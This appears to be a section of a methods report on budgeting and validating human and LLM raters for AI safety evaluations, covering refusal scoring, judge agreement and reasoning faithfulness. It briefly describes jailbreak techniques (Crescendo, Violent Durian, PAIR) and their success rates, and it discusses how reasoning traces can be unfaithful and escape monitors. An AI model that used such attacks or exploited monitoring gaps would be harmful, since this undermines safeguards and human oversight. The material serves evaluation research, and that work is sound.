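Three people per benchmark are too few to say much about non-experts in general, and Dev and colleagues call this part of their work a small, preliminary pilot. With 141 essays, the smallest difference they could detect with 80% power was 3.5 percentage points. After adjusting for who did the grading, they found a statistically significant difference of 3.0 points in GPT-4.1's favour, but studies with low power tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. For biology, the smallest detectable difference was 8.0 points, and the adjusted difference was 1.5 points, which was not significant. Dev and colleagues describe the biology result as equivalent accuracy, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference.

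The adjustment lowers the human error on the biology answers from 18.7% to 13.7%, which is a little odd because the same three research assistants graded the same 48 answers. GPT-4.1's advantage before the adjustment was 5.3 points. The adjusted figure probably comes from comparing GPT-4.1 with one of the assistants instead of with their average. If so, that assistant was nearly as accurate as GPT-4.1, and the other two were much worse.

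The savings also depend on existing expert labels, which were needed to measure GPT-4.1's accuracy. Three doctoral-level biologists had graded each of the 48 biology answers, for a total of 144 ratings. At five minutes each and $100 an hour (both assumptions), those ratings would cost $1,200, compared with $0.16 for the GPT-4.1 run. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that a team without such labels would have to pay for them. For a new task, paying people to check an LLM judge can therefore make up most of its cost, and the large savings come only if the team then scores many more responses.

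### Minutes per response on other tasks

Simple decisions take a minute or two. *SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) studied whether AI agents obey websites that forbid scraping, the automated copying of their content. For comparison, 180 people on Prolific decided whether to scrape each of 15 websites. The session took 20 to 40 minutes, or 1.3 to 2.7 minutes per website, including a short comprehension question about each one. Participants made the agents' decision themselves rather than rating the agents' output, but a yes-or-no decision after some optional reading is similar to judging a short response.

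Expert tasks can take far longer. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of having people answer questions from several AI benchmarks. It estimates that a short question about social bias takes 24 seconds, a grade-school maths problem 3.7 minutes, a competition maths problem about 12 minutes and a graduate-level science question about 35 minutes. Rating an answer may be quicker than producing one, especially with a good answer guide. But a rater who has to judge whether an unfamiliar argument is sound may need to work through the problem first, in which case these times are a reasonable guess for how long the rating will take.

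Reading alone can take an hour when the response is an agent transcript. The transcripts in TwistDNA can be tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At 0.75 words per token and 240 words a minute, a 20,000-token transcript takes about 62 minutes to read once. Paying an expert $100 an hour for that reading would cost just over $100. Raters can skim the routine steps, but they might miss an important step.

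Some studies also need raters to create the material they rate. In *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models* (Guo, Ji and colleagues, 2025), 82 current and former postgraduates worked with a model on a research task for up to 20 minutes per session, then scored it on nine aspects such as reliability and depth. The 604 valid sessions add up to as much as 201 hours, not counting the questionnaires. The nine scores from each session all describe the same conversation, so they can't replace more sessions.

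Interviews also take researchers' time. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of an AI research tool for 90 minutes each. With one interviewer in each session, that is 63 person-hours, half of them worked by the research team.

### Hourly rates and platform fees

Prolific's fee made up a quarter of what Imperial and colleagues spent on crowd raters. They paid each participant a flat $9, for a total of $1,620, and the fee added $540. The combined $2,160 came to $12 per person, or 80 cents per decision. Running the AI models cost the study $7,816, including preliminary experiments, so human raters are not always the largest expense.

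Each decision cost 80 cents, but one person's 15 decisions resemble one another, so they provide less information than 15 independent ones. For the websites that prohibit scraping, Imperial and colleagues estimated a design effect of 5.69, which makes the 1,350 decisions about those websites equivalent to about 237 independent ones, at $4.55 each.

Students and professionals cost more. Balepur and colleagues paid five computer science students $35 an hour to try an early version of their tool. For *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), Slaykovskiy, Zvegintsev and colleagues hired eight US recruiters through the freelancing site Upwork at $25 to $50 an hour. The recruiters read a search query and two LinkedIn profiles, chose the better candidate and wrote a short comment. The human labels cost $3,079 in total.

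Each comparison cost $3.45 if the 893 listed for the study include the 396 from a preliminary test, or $2.39 if those 396 were additional. At the recruiters' hourly rates, that implies between 3 and 8 minutes per comparison. The researchers work for the company behind one of the search tools they tested, which is a reason to be careful with their ranking of the tools but matters less for what they paid.

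Erol and colleagues give the example of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, which paid experts about $100 an hour to write and check questions. For competition maths, they use the $45 to $100 an hour that test-preparation tutors charge. A team hiring people to check mathematical reasoning could start from the same range.

| People | Task | Minutes each | Hourly rate | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
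| Crowdworkers | Answer a short question about social bias | 0.4 | $15 | $0.10 |
| Prolific participants | Decide whether to scrape a website | 1.3–2.7 | $12, plus a fee of one third | $0.80 |
| Recruiters | Choose the better of two candidates | 3–8 (implied) | $25–50 | $2.39–3.45 |
| Research assistants | Grade a biology answer | 5 | $60 with overhead | $5.00 |
| Administrative assistants | Grade a student essay | 6.4 | $60 with overhead | $6.38 |
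| Maths tutors | Solve a competition problem | 12 (estimate) | $45–100 | $9–20 |
| Scientists | Answer a graduate-level science question | 35 (estimate) | $100 | $58 |

The $58 in the last row is the experts' pay of $100 an hour multiplied by the 35 minutes that skilled people from outside the field took with full access to the web. Experts may well be faster, which would make the estimate too high.

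Rates for doctors and security specialists vary with seniority and country, so a team that needs them should get quotes before fixing its sample size. Each extra $60 an hour adds $1 to the cost of a minute of rating. At an assumed $200 an hour, a five-minute rating costs $16.67 and 200 ratings cost $3,333.

### Training, screening and checking

Raters need training before their ratings count, and the team should pay them for that time. The essay graders in Dev and colleagues' study first scored eight practice essays and saw the correct score after each one. If the practice essays took as long as the real ones, training added 51 minutes per person, or 17%, to the five hours of grading.

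Each rater has to be trained, so spreading the work over more people costs more, though it reduces the influence of any one rater's habits. Suppose a study needs 1,000 ratings at five minutes each, or 83 hours of work. Training 10 raters for 50 minutes each adds 8 hours, while training 50 raters adds 42. A large group of raters therefore makes more sense when the rubric is quick to explain than when it is complicated.

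Screening raters also adds to the cost. Slaykovskiy and colleagues gave every recruiter a test batch of about 50 comparisons without saying it was a test, so that nobody would make a special effort, and checked how often each recruiter agreed with the majority. If the test batch was in addition to the main work, it accounted for 31% of all the labels.

The screening found large differences between recruiters, who agreed with the majority between 53% and 74% of the time on a task where guessing gives about 50%. With so few comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the order of the recruiters in the middle means little. Judging people by how often they agree with the majority can also penalise the one person who notices a subtle problem. In this study, the final ranking of the search tools was the same whether it used all eight recruiters or only the four who agreed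 most with the majority. Selecting raters would matter more in a study that needs a reliable label for each response.

Shorter tests, such as the ten-example quiz in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, are cheaper. Teams can also mix responses with known labels into the ordinary rating work. If 5% of responses are such checks, rating takes about 5% longer, and people must first agree on the correct labels. Dev and colleagues used no such checks and only verified that scores were within the allowed range.

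Some paid work will end up unused. The 604 sessions in Guo and colleagues' study are those left after they excluded raters whose rankings correlated too weakly with everyone else's. A team that expects to drop a tenth of its ratings needs to order about 11% more than its calculated sample size.

Settling a disagreement takes longer than rating the response did. Suppose two people each rate the same 200 responses at five minutes per response, which takes 33 hours of work in total. If they disagree on 30 responses and discuss each for 10 minutes, that adds 10 hours of work, or 30%. These numbers are assumptions, but the percentage rises quickly when a study contains many ambiguous refusals.

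Researchers do much of the most skilled work themselves, so it never appears in a budget. Imperial and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the scraping rules of 1,895 websites, then checked 15% of the labels by hand. That meant reading the legal terms of about 284 websites, and the paper's human costs of $2,160 don't include this work. Two of the paper's three authors are legal professionals, whose time would have been expensive.

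### Ethics review and hazardous material

Studies that recruit people usually go through an ethics review at the researchers' institution. The committee at Dev and colleagues' institution exempted their study. The Hebrew University's board approved Imperial and colleagues' study, in which participants received a consent form at the start and an explanation of the study's purpose at the end. The review may cost little, but researchers can't start collecting ratings until it is over, so they need to allow time for it.

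Hazardous material limits who can do the rating. Dev and colleagues withheld the biology and DNA benchmarks, along with the human grades of the biology answers, because the content could help someone do harm. A team with similar material can't post its responses on a crowd platform, where any worker could copy them. It has to use its own staff or vetted contractors, so the realistic price is closer to the $60 an hour that Dev and colleagues paid than to Prolific's $16. If raters need a security clearance, the team should look for people who already hold one, since a new application could easily take longer than the study.

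### Paying by the item or by the hour

Platforms often let researchers pay a fixed price per task, which makes the budget easy to predict but means that raters earn more per hour if they hurry. The $9 that Imperial and colleagues paid comes to $13.50 an hour for someone who takes 40 minutes, $27 for someone who takes 20, and $54 for someone who clicks through in 10.

Rushed rating can make a model look safer than it is. Responses range from one-line refusals to pages of instructions, so a flat rate per response pays poorly for the long ones and gives raters a reason to skim them. A hurried rater might read the opening of the phishing reply, see that the model declines, and label it a refusal without reaching the list of features at the end. Paying more for longer responses, or paying by the hour, removes much of the incentive to skim.

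Raters paid by the hour earn more if they work slowly. Dev and colleagues paid hourly and suggested how long the job should take, which limits the cost but can also affect how carefully people read.

With either method, software can record how long raters spend on each response. Imperial and colleagues logged the time participants spent on every screen and how far they scrolled through the legal documents, to find out who had consulted them. A safety team could use the same data to find raters who rush. At 240 words a minute, a 600-word response takes two and a half minutes to read, so a label entered after 20 seconds is worth checking, though it may be correct, since some responses are plainly harmful from the first sentence.

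### Does higher pay buy better ratings?

Higher pay can attract people with rarer knowledge, but the hourly rate doesn't reliably predict accuracy. The research assistants who graded biology answers cost $60 an hour, and their grades were further from the experts' than GPT-4.1's were. The recruiters all came from the same pay band and had successfully completed similar projects, yet their agreement with the majority differed by 21 points. Neither study varied pay for the same task, so neither can show how a raise would have affected accuracy.

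A team could test this by randomly offering two pay rates in a pilot. Telling 80% accuracy from 85% takes 903 ratings at each pay rate by the usual formula, or about 150 hours of work in total at five minutes per rating. It would take more if each person's errors tend to be alike. Only a team that hires raters all year round is likely to earn that money back. For a single study, a short test batch is probably a better use of the money because it measures accuracy directly.

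### Fair pay and disturbing material

The ethics code of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires researchers to pay data workers at least the minimum wage of the country where the researchers collect the data. The federal minimum in the United States is $7.25 an hour, below Prolific's recommended $12. With a fixed payment per task, slow workers can earn less than either figure per hour even if the average worker earns more. At $9 per session, somebody who takes 75 minutes earns $7.20 an hour.

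Imperial and colleagues seem to have allowed for slower workers. Their consent form told participants to expect 45 minutes, which makes the $9 payment exactly $12 an hour. Most participants presumably finished sooner, since the paper reports 20 to 40 minutes. Paying for the time slower workers need costs more, but it also reduces the pressure to rush. Paying for 30 minutes at the same rate would have lowered the payment to $6 and the total cost from $2,160 to $1,440.

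Responses in safety studies may describe violence, abuse or self-harm. Raters should know this before they accept the work, and they should be able to stop without losing money. Participants in the scraping study could withdraw at any time and keep their pay, although its material was harmless. More people are likely to withdraw when the material is disturbing, and the team then pays for both the unfinished work and the replacements.

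If raters get a paid 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of work (an assumption), 50 hours of rating means paying for 60 hours. That adds $160 at $16 an hour and $600 at $60. Counselling, if the team offers it, is a separate cost that depends on how many people use it.

With a larger group of raters, each person also sees less of the worst material. For 1,000 responses, 10 raters would read 100 each, while 50 would read 20 each. The 34 extra hours of training would cost about $540 at Prolific's rate, a modest price for limiting exposure.

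## How reliably can ambiguous refusals be scored?

Software costs much less than human raters, so a team will want to use it to score as many responses as it can. Many refusals are easy to score because the model declines in one line. But careful people disagree about how to label a reply in which the model declines and then helps anyway, changes the subject, answers a safer question than the one the user asked, or complies but gives a useless answer.

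The table illustrates a five-level scale with a harmless request. A bookshop's chatbot has instructions not to reveal endings, and a customer asks who the murderer is in a detective novel. The last three columns show whether each reply would count as compliance under a strict cut-off, a loose cut-off and a search for phrases such as "I can't" or "I won't".

| Level | Example reply | Strict | Loose | Phrase search |
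|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't reveal the ending." | No | No | No |
| Indirect refusal | "She is famous for her twists. Which of her books have you read?" | No | No | Yes |
| Safe help | "I won't spoil it, but here is how to spot a false clue." | No | No | No |
| Partial compliance | "I can't name the murderer, but it's one of the two sisters." | No | Yes | No |
| Full compliance | "Spoiler warning: it was the gardener." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

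Four of the levels come from *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for attacking models and scoring their responses. The safe help level comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). Wang and colleagues define full compliance as giving the user a harmful capability, and partial compliance as giving something incomplete that the user could still act on. A disclaimer therefore doesn't lower the level of a reply that contains full instructions. *MUSE* has a separate category for replies with no usable content.

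Useless compliance is hard to place on any scale. If the chatbot confidently names the cook in a novel that has no cook, the raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would count the reply, because they judged whether the model was trying to comply. It probably wouldn't count under Wang and colleagues' definition, because the customer learns nothing. A team has to choose one of these rules before rating starts.

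### How the cut-off changes the reported rate

Wang and colleagues tested six models with 200 harmful requests. When they sent the requests as plain text, the models complied fully with 3.1% of them and at least partially with 4.4%. Counting partial compliance made little difference because nearly every response was some kind of refusal.

It mattered much more under attacks that gave each model up to ten chances to comply. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Violent Durian applies pressure from the start, for example by claiming authority or urgency. PAIR keeps rewriting a single prompt. The table classifies each attempt by its most compliant response, and the last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

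| Attack | Full compliance only | Partial compliance included | Everything except direct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 28.5% | 72.6% | 100% |
| Violent Durian | 27.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| PAIR | 74.8% | 92.9% | 99% |

With the strict cut-off, Crescendo and Violent Durian look equally effective. With the loose one, Crescendo succeeds twice as often as Violent Durian. Collecting more responses would not settle which description is right, because the 44-point gap between Crescendo's strict and loose rates comes from the definition of success. The margin of error on its strict rate is much smaller, about 2.6 points by the simple formula.

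*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) found similar swings when an LLM judge scored harmful guidance from five open-weight models on a scale of 1 to 5. For requests to help with corruption, the compliance rate was 45.3% when a score of 2 or more counted as compliance, 21.7% when the cut-off was 3, and 3.3% when it was 4. For requests to design surveillance systems, the rates were 88.0%, 85.7% and 56.7%. The ranking of the study's seven topics changed much less than the rates did. Comparisons are therefore often safer than absolute rates, although they can also depend on the cut-off, as with Crescendo and Violent Durian. The simplest protection is to report both rates, as Wang and colleagues do.

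### What text matching catches and misses

In early studies of attacks on models, researchers often searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. This method costs almost nothing and catches one-line refusals well.

The bookshop table shows the search's two main mistakes. It counts the indirect refusal as compliance because the reply contains no stock phrase, and it counts the partial compliance as a refusal because the reply opens with "I can't". It would also count the phishing reply as a refusal. These mistakes push the reported rate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

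The first mistake can be very large. A search that recognised every direct refusal and never mistook anything else for one would report the rates in the last column of the table of attacks. For Crescendo that rate is 100%, because every attempt drew at least one response that wasn't a direct refusal. A real search would report a lower figure, partly because it would mistake some partial compliances that open with an apology for refusals. That figure would be closer to the truth only because one mistake had offset part of the other.

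According to Wang and colleagues, the 2024 study that introduced the StrongREJECT scorer found that existing automated scorers substantially overstated how often attacks worked, compared with human judgement. It also found that attacks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, which helps explain why some compliant answers are useless.

Other benchmarks from the period already sorted responses into more than two categories. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that XSTest, which checks whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous, separated full refusals, partial refusals and compliance. Do-Not-Answer had six categories, including correcting a false premise and giving advice with caveats.

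Text matching can still score very short replies. A 15-word reply that contains "I can't help with that" has little room for harmful instructions, so a team could accept the match there and send longer replies to an LLM judge or a person. The length limit is a guess until the team has checked it on its own responses.

### Agreement between a judge and people, level by level

LLM judges read the whole reply, so they can recognise an indirect refusal. Wang and colleagues tested how well they do this by comparing GPT-5.2's labels with their own on 140 responses, most of which GPT-5.2 had labelled full or partial compliance. The labels matched on 66.4% of the responses (kappa 0.55). The table shows agreement by label, with counts calculated from the published rates.

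| Label | Judge | People | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 50 | 31 | 29 |
| Partial compliance | 50 | 46 | 33 |
| Indirect refusal | 26 | 35 | 18 |
| Direct refusal | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| No usable response | 2 | 15 | 2 |

The judge and people mostly agreed on direct refusals. People confirmed 11 of the 12 responses that the judge called direct refusals, and the judge found 11 of the 13 that people identified. Together, these rates give an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. For full compliance, the judge found 29 of the 31 cases that people identified, a recall (sensitivity) of 0.94. But people confirmed only 29 of the 50 responses that the judge called full compliance, a precision of 0.58.

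The precision is more reliable than the recall. Wang and colleagues chose the sample by the judge's labels, taking 50 responses that it had called full compliance, so the share that people confirmed should hold for similar responses elsewhere. The recall depends on the mix of labels in the sample. The judge missed two full compliances among the 90 responses with other labels, and those labels are far more common in ordinary use, so it probably misses more than 6% of full compliances there.

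Low precision also matters more than usual in this study because an attack ends as soon as the judge labels a response full compliance, and each attempt includes up to ten responses that could be mislabeled. If people confirmed 58% of Crescendo's successes, its strict rate would fall from 28.5% to about 17%, though some of the attempts they rejected might have succeeded if they had continued.

In the paper, the judge and the people had a kappa of 0.61 on the 140 responses when separating full compliance from everything else. Reweighting the sample so that each of the judge's labels counted as often as it occurs in the full data raised this to 0.67. Two people who labelled the same 50 responses had a kappa of 0.56 on this distinction. People therefore had about as much trouble with it as the judge did, although the samples differ.

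People agreed more when the question was whether a response gave any usable help, with a kappa of 0.69, so Wang and colleagues treat the loose rate as their main measure. The judge's agreement with people was no better on that question, with a kappa of 0.57.

Switching judges can change the rate as much as moving the cut-off. On a separate sample of 190 responses, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. Trained classifiers also have a built-in cut-off. Wang and colleagues ran the classifier WildGuard on 290 responses to attacks, and it flagged 59% as harmful. GPT-5.2 had labelled 35% of the same responses as full compliance and 69% as at least partial compliance, so WildGuard's cut-off apparently lies between the strict and loose ones.

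### Why consistent judges can still be wrong

Gupta and Tanwisuth had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, label each of 2.46 million responses three times, using differently worded prompts. The three labels matched for 80.2% of compliances, 62.3% of refusals and 48.3% of safe help. These figures measure the model's consistency, not its accuracy.

Some of the inconsistency probably came from the prompts. One prompt instructed the judge to label a reply as compliance if it refused but then gave the requested content. Another ranked refusal above compliance for mixed replies, so the same reply would count as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth intended the prompts to be equivalent, but these two conflicted on one of the most common kinds of ambiguous refusal.

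To check the judge's accuracy, one person labelled 105 responses from three recent models. The judge's final label matched 35 of the person's 38 compliances and 18 of the 21 refusals, but only 5 of the 27 cases of safe help. It labelled 15 of the other 22 as compliance. In one case, a model declined to reproduce a long excerpt from a book and summarised it instead, and the judge labelled this compliance.

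The person made mistakes too. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed those 15 responses with AI assistance and found that seven contained no visible refusal or limit, so they didn't meet the written definition of safe help. Another three rejected a harmful premise and then gave facts, and such responses are hard to classify without knowing what the user asked. Neither the judge nor the person could see the request, and showing it to both would be a cheap improvement.

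The results look better in *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that process sound and images as well as text. Five LLM judges voted on separate yes-or-no questions, including whether the model refused and whether its response was harmful. On 500 responses, agreement between the judges' majority vote and that of three people had a kappa of 0.83 for refusal and 0.78 for harm. The average was 0.82, including a third question about whether the model had understood the input.

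Yes-or-no questions are easier than a five-way choice, but the samples also differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the simpler questions. Pan and colleagues sampled in proportion to the models and types of input they tested, while Wang and colleagues took 100 of their 140 responses from the two labels that are hardest to tell apart. Asking about refusal and harm separately also allows a reply that declines and then helps to get a "yes" on both, so nobody has to decide which matters more.

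Two judges can also agree on a yes-or-no label while giving different scores. In Bugaud's study, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 agreed on 94.9% of compliance labels in a sample of 140, but gave exactly the same score for harmful guidance only 63.0% of the time and for strength of refusal only 41.3%. Most of the differences in score didn't cross the cut-off of 3. A study that used a cut-off of 2 or 4 would need to measure agreement again.

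### Quality and specialised advice

*PsychoSafe* scored whether a model refused separately from how well it refused. On 50 answers, its automated judge mostly agreed with two human raters on whether the answer refused (kappas of 0.79 and 0.65) and whether it pointed the user to outside help (1.00 and 0.89). Agreement was much lower on psychological grounding (0.26 and 0.18) and relevance to the user's situation (0.19 and 0.26).

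The two raters also agreed poorly with each other on grounding (kappa 0.20) and relevance (0.29), though they agreed well on refusal (0.85). A judge can't match both raters when they disagree, so paying for a better one would have done little good. Unweighted kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, though, and the judge was within one point of each rater on 70% to 90% of answers. On grounding, the judge differed from one rater by an average of 0.26 points when that rater gave a 1 or a 5, and by 1.26 points when the rater gave a score in between.

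Scoring reliability also depends on subject matter. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six LLM judges the same responses to requests involving violence and other obvious harms, and to requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters.

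Agreement between the judges on whether the English responses were safe had an alpha of 0.60 for the obvious harms and −0.04 for regulated advice. Their labels for the advice matched 74% of the time, but that was no better than chance because most of the judges labelled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, and its stated reason was that language models should not give such advice, so the judges were applying different definitions of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their results can't show which judge was right, but they do show that a study's conclusion could depend on which judge the researchers picked.

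They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. One response predicted a person's credit score in a single sentence with no caveats. The judge rated it safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation, giving the lack of warnings as the reason. If the main risk is that a response omits something, a person should check it even when the judge seems confident.

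### Which labels to automate, and which to give to people

These results suggest that a tested LLM judge can usually score direct refusals and simple facts, such as whether a reply mentions a helpline. People should check full and partial compliance, safe help, the quality of a refusal, advice in specialised fields, and anything the judge can't score. A content filter stopped Wang and colleagues' judge from labelling 30 responses in their validation sample. People found that all 30 were refusals or had no usable content, but blocked responses in other studies might include the most harmful ones.

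Sending difficult responses to human raters helps only if the raters agree with one another, so the next step is to write down what partial compliance means. If the definition is "some relevant information", each rater has to decide how much is enough. For the detective novel, a better definition would be that a reply partially complies if it rules out at least one suspect that the cover text doesn't. Similarly, a reply to a harmful request could count as partial compliance if it gives a step that the user could carry out and that was not in the request.

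The written definition should also settle the recurring arguments:

- whether a refusal followed by the requested content counts as compliance
- whether warnings can lower the level
- whether content has to be correct to count
- whether an alternative counts as safe help if the model never says that it is declining anything

Two people can then label 50 responses separately, discuss their disagreements, revise the definition and label another 50. The second set must be new because they may remember their decisions on the first. At five minutes per rating, the 200 ratings take about 17 hours and cost $1,000 at $60 an hour, plus the time for discussion. None of these studies measured agreement before and after clarifying a definition, so we don't know how much agreement would rise. If the second kappa is still low, the label is too vague to report on its own, and the team can merge two levels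 before paying for the main study.

After this, the team can test whether an LLM judge, prompted with the same definition and examples, follows a rule that people have already shown they can follow. A team that tests the judge first can't tell whether a low kappa is due to a poor judge or a poor definition.

### Routing responses and auditing the rest

Many teams save money by having people review only the responses the software marks as uncertain. Pan and colleagues sent a response to people when their five judges split three to two, which happened for 11.6% of the harm labels. The rest kept the label that at least four judges had chosen.

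Some of those labels will be wrong. The majority vote matched the human labels on 89.6% of the 500 test responses, so it made about 52 errors. At the same rate of narrow splits, people would review 58 of the 500. Even if the majority was wrong on half of those, which is an assumption, review would catch only 29 errors. The other 23 would be among the 442 responses that nobody reviews, an error rate of about 5%. At these rates, in a study of 10,000 responses, people would review 1,160 and about 460 errors would remain.

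The method misses these errors because it depends on disagreement between judges, and judges with the same weakness agree. Gupta and Tanwisuth's system marked 0.2% of its responses for human review, but a person who labelled 105 of the responses disagreed with 31% of the final labels. That gap is too large to ignore, even though some of the disagreements were the person's own mistakes and the 105 responses came only from the three proprietary models in the study.

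Reviewing only the responses that the judge calls harmful removes false positives but misses false negatives. In Wang and colleagues' test with plain requests, the judge labelled about 53 of 1,200 responses as full or partial compliance. People could check all 53 in under five hours, but they would never see harmful responses among the 1,147 that the judge called refusals or unusable, so any error in the corrected rate would make it too low.

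The remedy is to have people also rate a random sample of the responses that the software didn't flag. If a sample of 150 contained no harmful responses, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 2%, or about 23 missed among the 1,147 unflagged responses. That is a lot compared with the 53 that the software found. A sample of 300 with no harmful responses would lower the limit to about 11. When harmful responses are rare, checking the unflagged responses can therefore take more work than checking the flagged ones.

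In the larger example, an audit of 203 responses would estimate an error rate near 5% to within 3 percentage points. It would take 17 hours, compared with 97 hours for the 1,160 narrow splits. The sample has to be random, because responses picked for looking suspicious will contain more errors than usual and can't be used to calculate the overall rate. The team should mix the audited responses with the flagged ones and hide the software's labels, so that raters don't assume the audited ones are fine.

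Raters should record the direction of each error as well as the total number of errors. Errors that cancel out leave the overall rate about right, but any analysis of which requests succeeded will be wrong. If nearly all the errors go one way, the reported rate is biased and the team needs to correct it. Rewriting the judge's prompt may also help, but the team then has to draw a new audit sample, because it used the old one to test the previous prompt.

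## How reliably can the quality of reasoning be scored?

The two raters in *PsychoSafe* agreed on whether an answer was a refusal but not on how well grounded it was. Arguments are difficult to judge in the same way, because "good reasoning" combines four properties that require different kinds of evidence to assess.

Suppose a runner does three 60-metre sprints a day, three days a week, and a model has to work out the weekly distance. It writes this trace: "Three sprints on three days makes nine sprints. Each sprint is 60 metres. Nine times 60 is 540." The table shows how the trace could fail on each property.

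| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can a reader follow the trace? | The model writes the same steps in a code |
| Coverage | Are the necessary steps there? | The trace contains only "Each sprint is 60 metres, so 540" |
| Validity | Does each step follow? | "Three sprints on three days makes six sprints" |
| Faithfulness | Did these steps produce the answer? | The model remembered 540 from its training and wrote the steps as decoration |

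Readers can find failures of legibility, coverage and validity in the text of a trace, but an unfaithful trace can have exactly the same text as a faithful one. The trace has the same three correct sentences whether the model worked out 540 or remembered it, so hiring more raters wouldn't help to tell the two cases apart. Human ratings therefore can't serve as reference labels for faithfulness, and a team has to run experiments on the model instead.

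The definitions of legibility and coverage come from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on whether people can monitor the reasoning that models write out. A trace has full coverage if someone with the user's expertise could reach the same output without adding any non-trivial steps. Coverage therefore depends on the reader, since a mathematician can fill a gap that would stop a schoolchild, and a rubric should specify the reader's expertise. The two properties also vary separately, since a trace in a foreign language can have full coverage, and even perfect legibility doesn't guarantee that a trace is correct.

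### What readers miss about faithfulness

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested the faithfulness of two open models' reasoning on 15 simple maths problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates.

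The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time. Base pay was £11 for an hour's work, or 22 pence per judgement. The study's 4,000 judgements were therefore cheap, but they would have been almost worthless as labels.

One question used a sprint problem like the one above and asked which earlier sentence had influenced the model's statement "Each sprint is 60 meters". The answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably pick another candidate, which restated the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting that restatement probably made no difference because the model could still read the number in the problem itself.

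This test does not establish whether the trace produced the answer, because deleting a sentence can change the wording of the next one without affecting the result. The problems were also easy, and both models solved all of them. Emmons and colleagues argue that a trace may be a rationalisation on easy tasks, but that a model has to reason in the trace when the task is hard enough. Readers might therefore do better on hard problems.

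Experiments like this use computing time instead of raters' time. A 30-sentence trace has 406 pairs of sentences to test, and a 240-sentence trace has 28,441, so a team would test a random sample of pairs. The team also needs a model whose trace it can edit. Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, and ratings of a summary provide little information about the full trace.

Readers also struggle to predict from a model's reasoning what it will do next. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), seven computer science graduate students received 60 harmful requests with the model's reasoning traces but not its responses, and predicted whether each response would be safe. Some first received 100 labelled examples.

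| Group | F1 for safe responses | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 0.52 | 76% | 0.29 |
| Without examples | 0.57 | 78% | 0.50 |

A person who always answered "unsafe" could have achieved about the same accuracy, because up to 75% of the responses in the datasets were unsafe. With only three or four people in each group, the study can't show that the examples did harm, but the examples clearly weren't much help. One student estimated that studying them properly would take at least 12 hours. Others had relied on the length of the trace or on words such as "illegal", and found that neither consistently predicted the outcome. A trace could call a request illegal and still lead to a response that granted it.

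LLM judges that read the same text had similar trouble. On one full benchmark, GPT-4.1-nano had an F1 of 0.52, while a simple statistical classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 0.69. The activations therefore carried information that the judge didn't get from the text. However, the benchmarks' own automated scorers produced the labels, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

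Emmons and colleagues treat a mismatch between the reasoning trace and the model's response as a separate problem from faithfulness. It is easier to handle because people can read the response. A team that wants to know whether responses are harmful should pay raters to read the responses rather than the traces.

### How far people agree about good reasoning

Geopolitical forecasting is a good place to study ratings of reasoning because predictions can later be checked against events. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a tournament in which forecasters wrote short rationales for their predictions. Other experienced forecasters rated the usefulness of the rationales on a five-point scale, using a shared checklist of good forecasting habits. Among 850 pairs of raters who had scored at least 100 of the same rationales,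 the average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33.

A coarser scale didn't make the scores more reliable. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the ratings to two levels, kappa fell to 0.12, and the raters agreed on 68.6% of rationales.

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.33, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a study must average nine raters' scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. For 200 rationales, that means 1,800 ratings. If we assume two minutes per rating and pay of $100 an hour, the ratings would take 60 hours and cost $6,000. A study that reports only the average quality of a model's reasoning can use one rating per response.

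Each rationale in this study had about 11 ratings, so by the same formula the average rating has a reliability of about 0.85. Yet the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Luck explains part of this, since a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong, but not all of it, because a score built from an LLM's ratings correlated at 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts.

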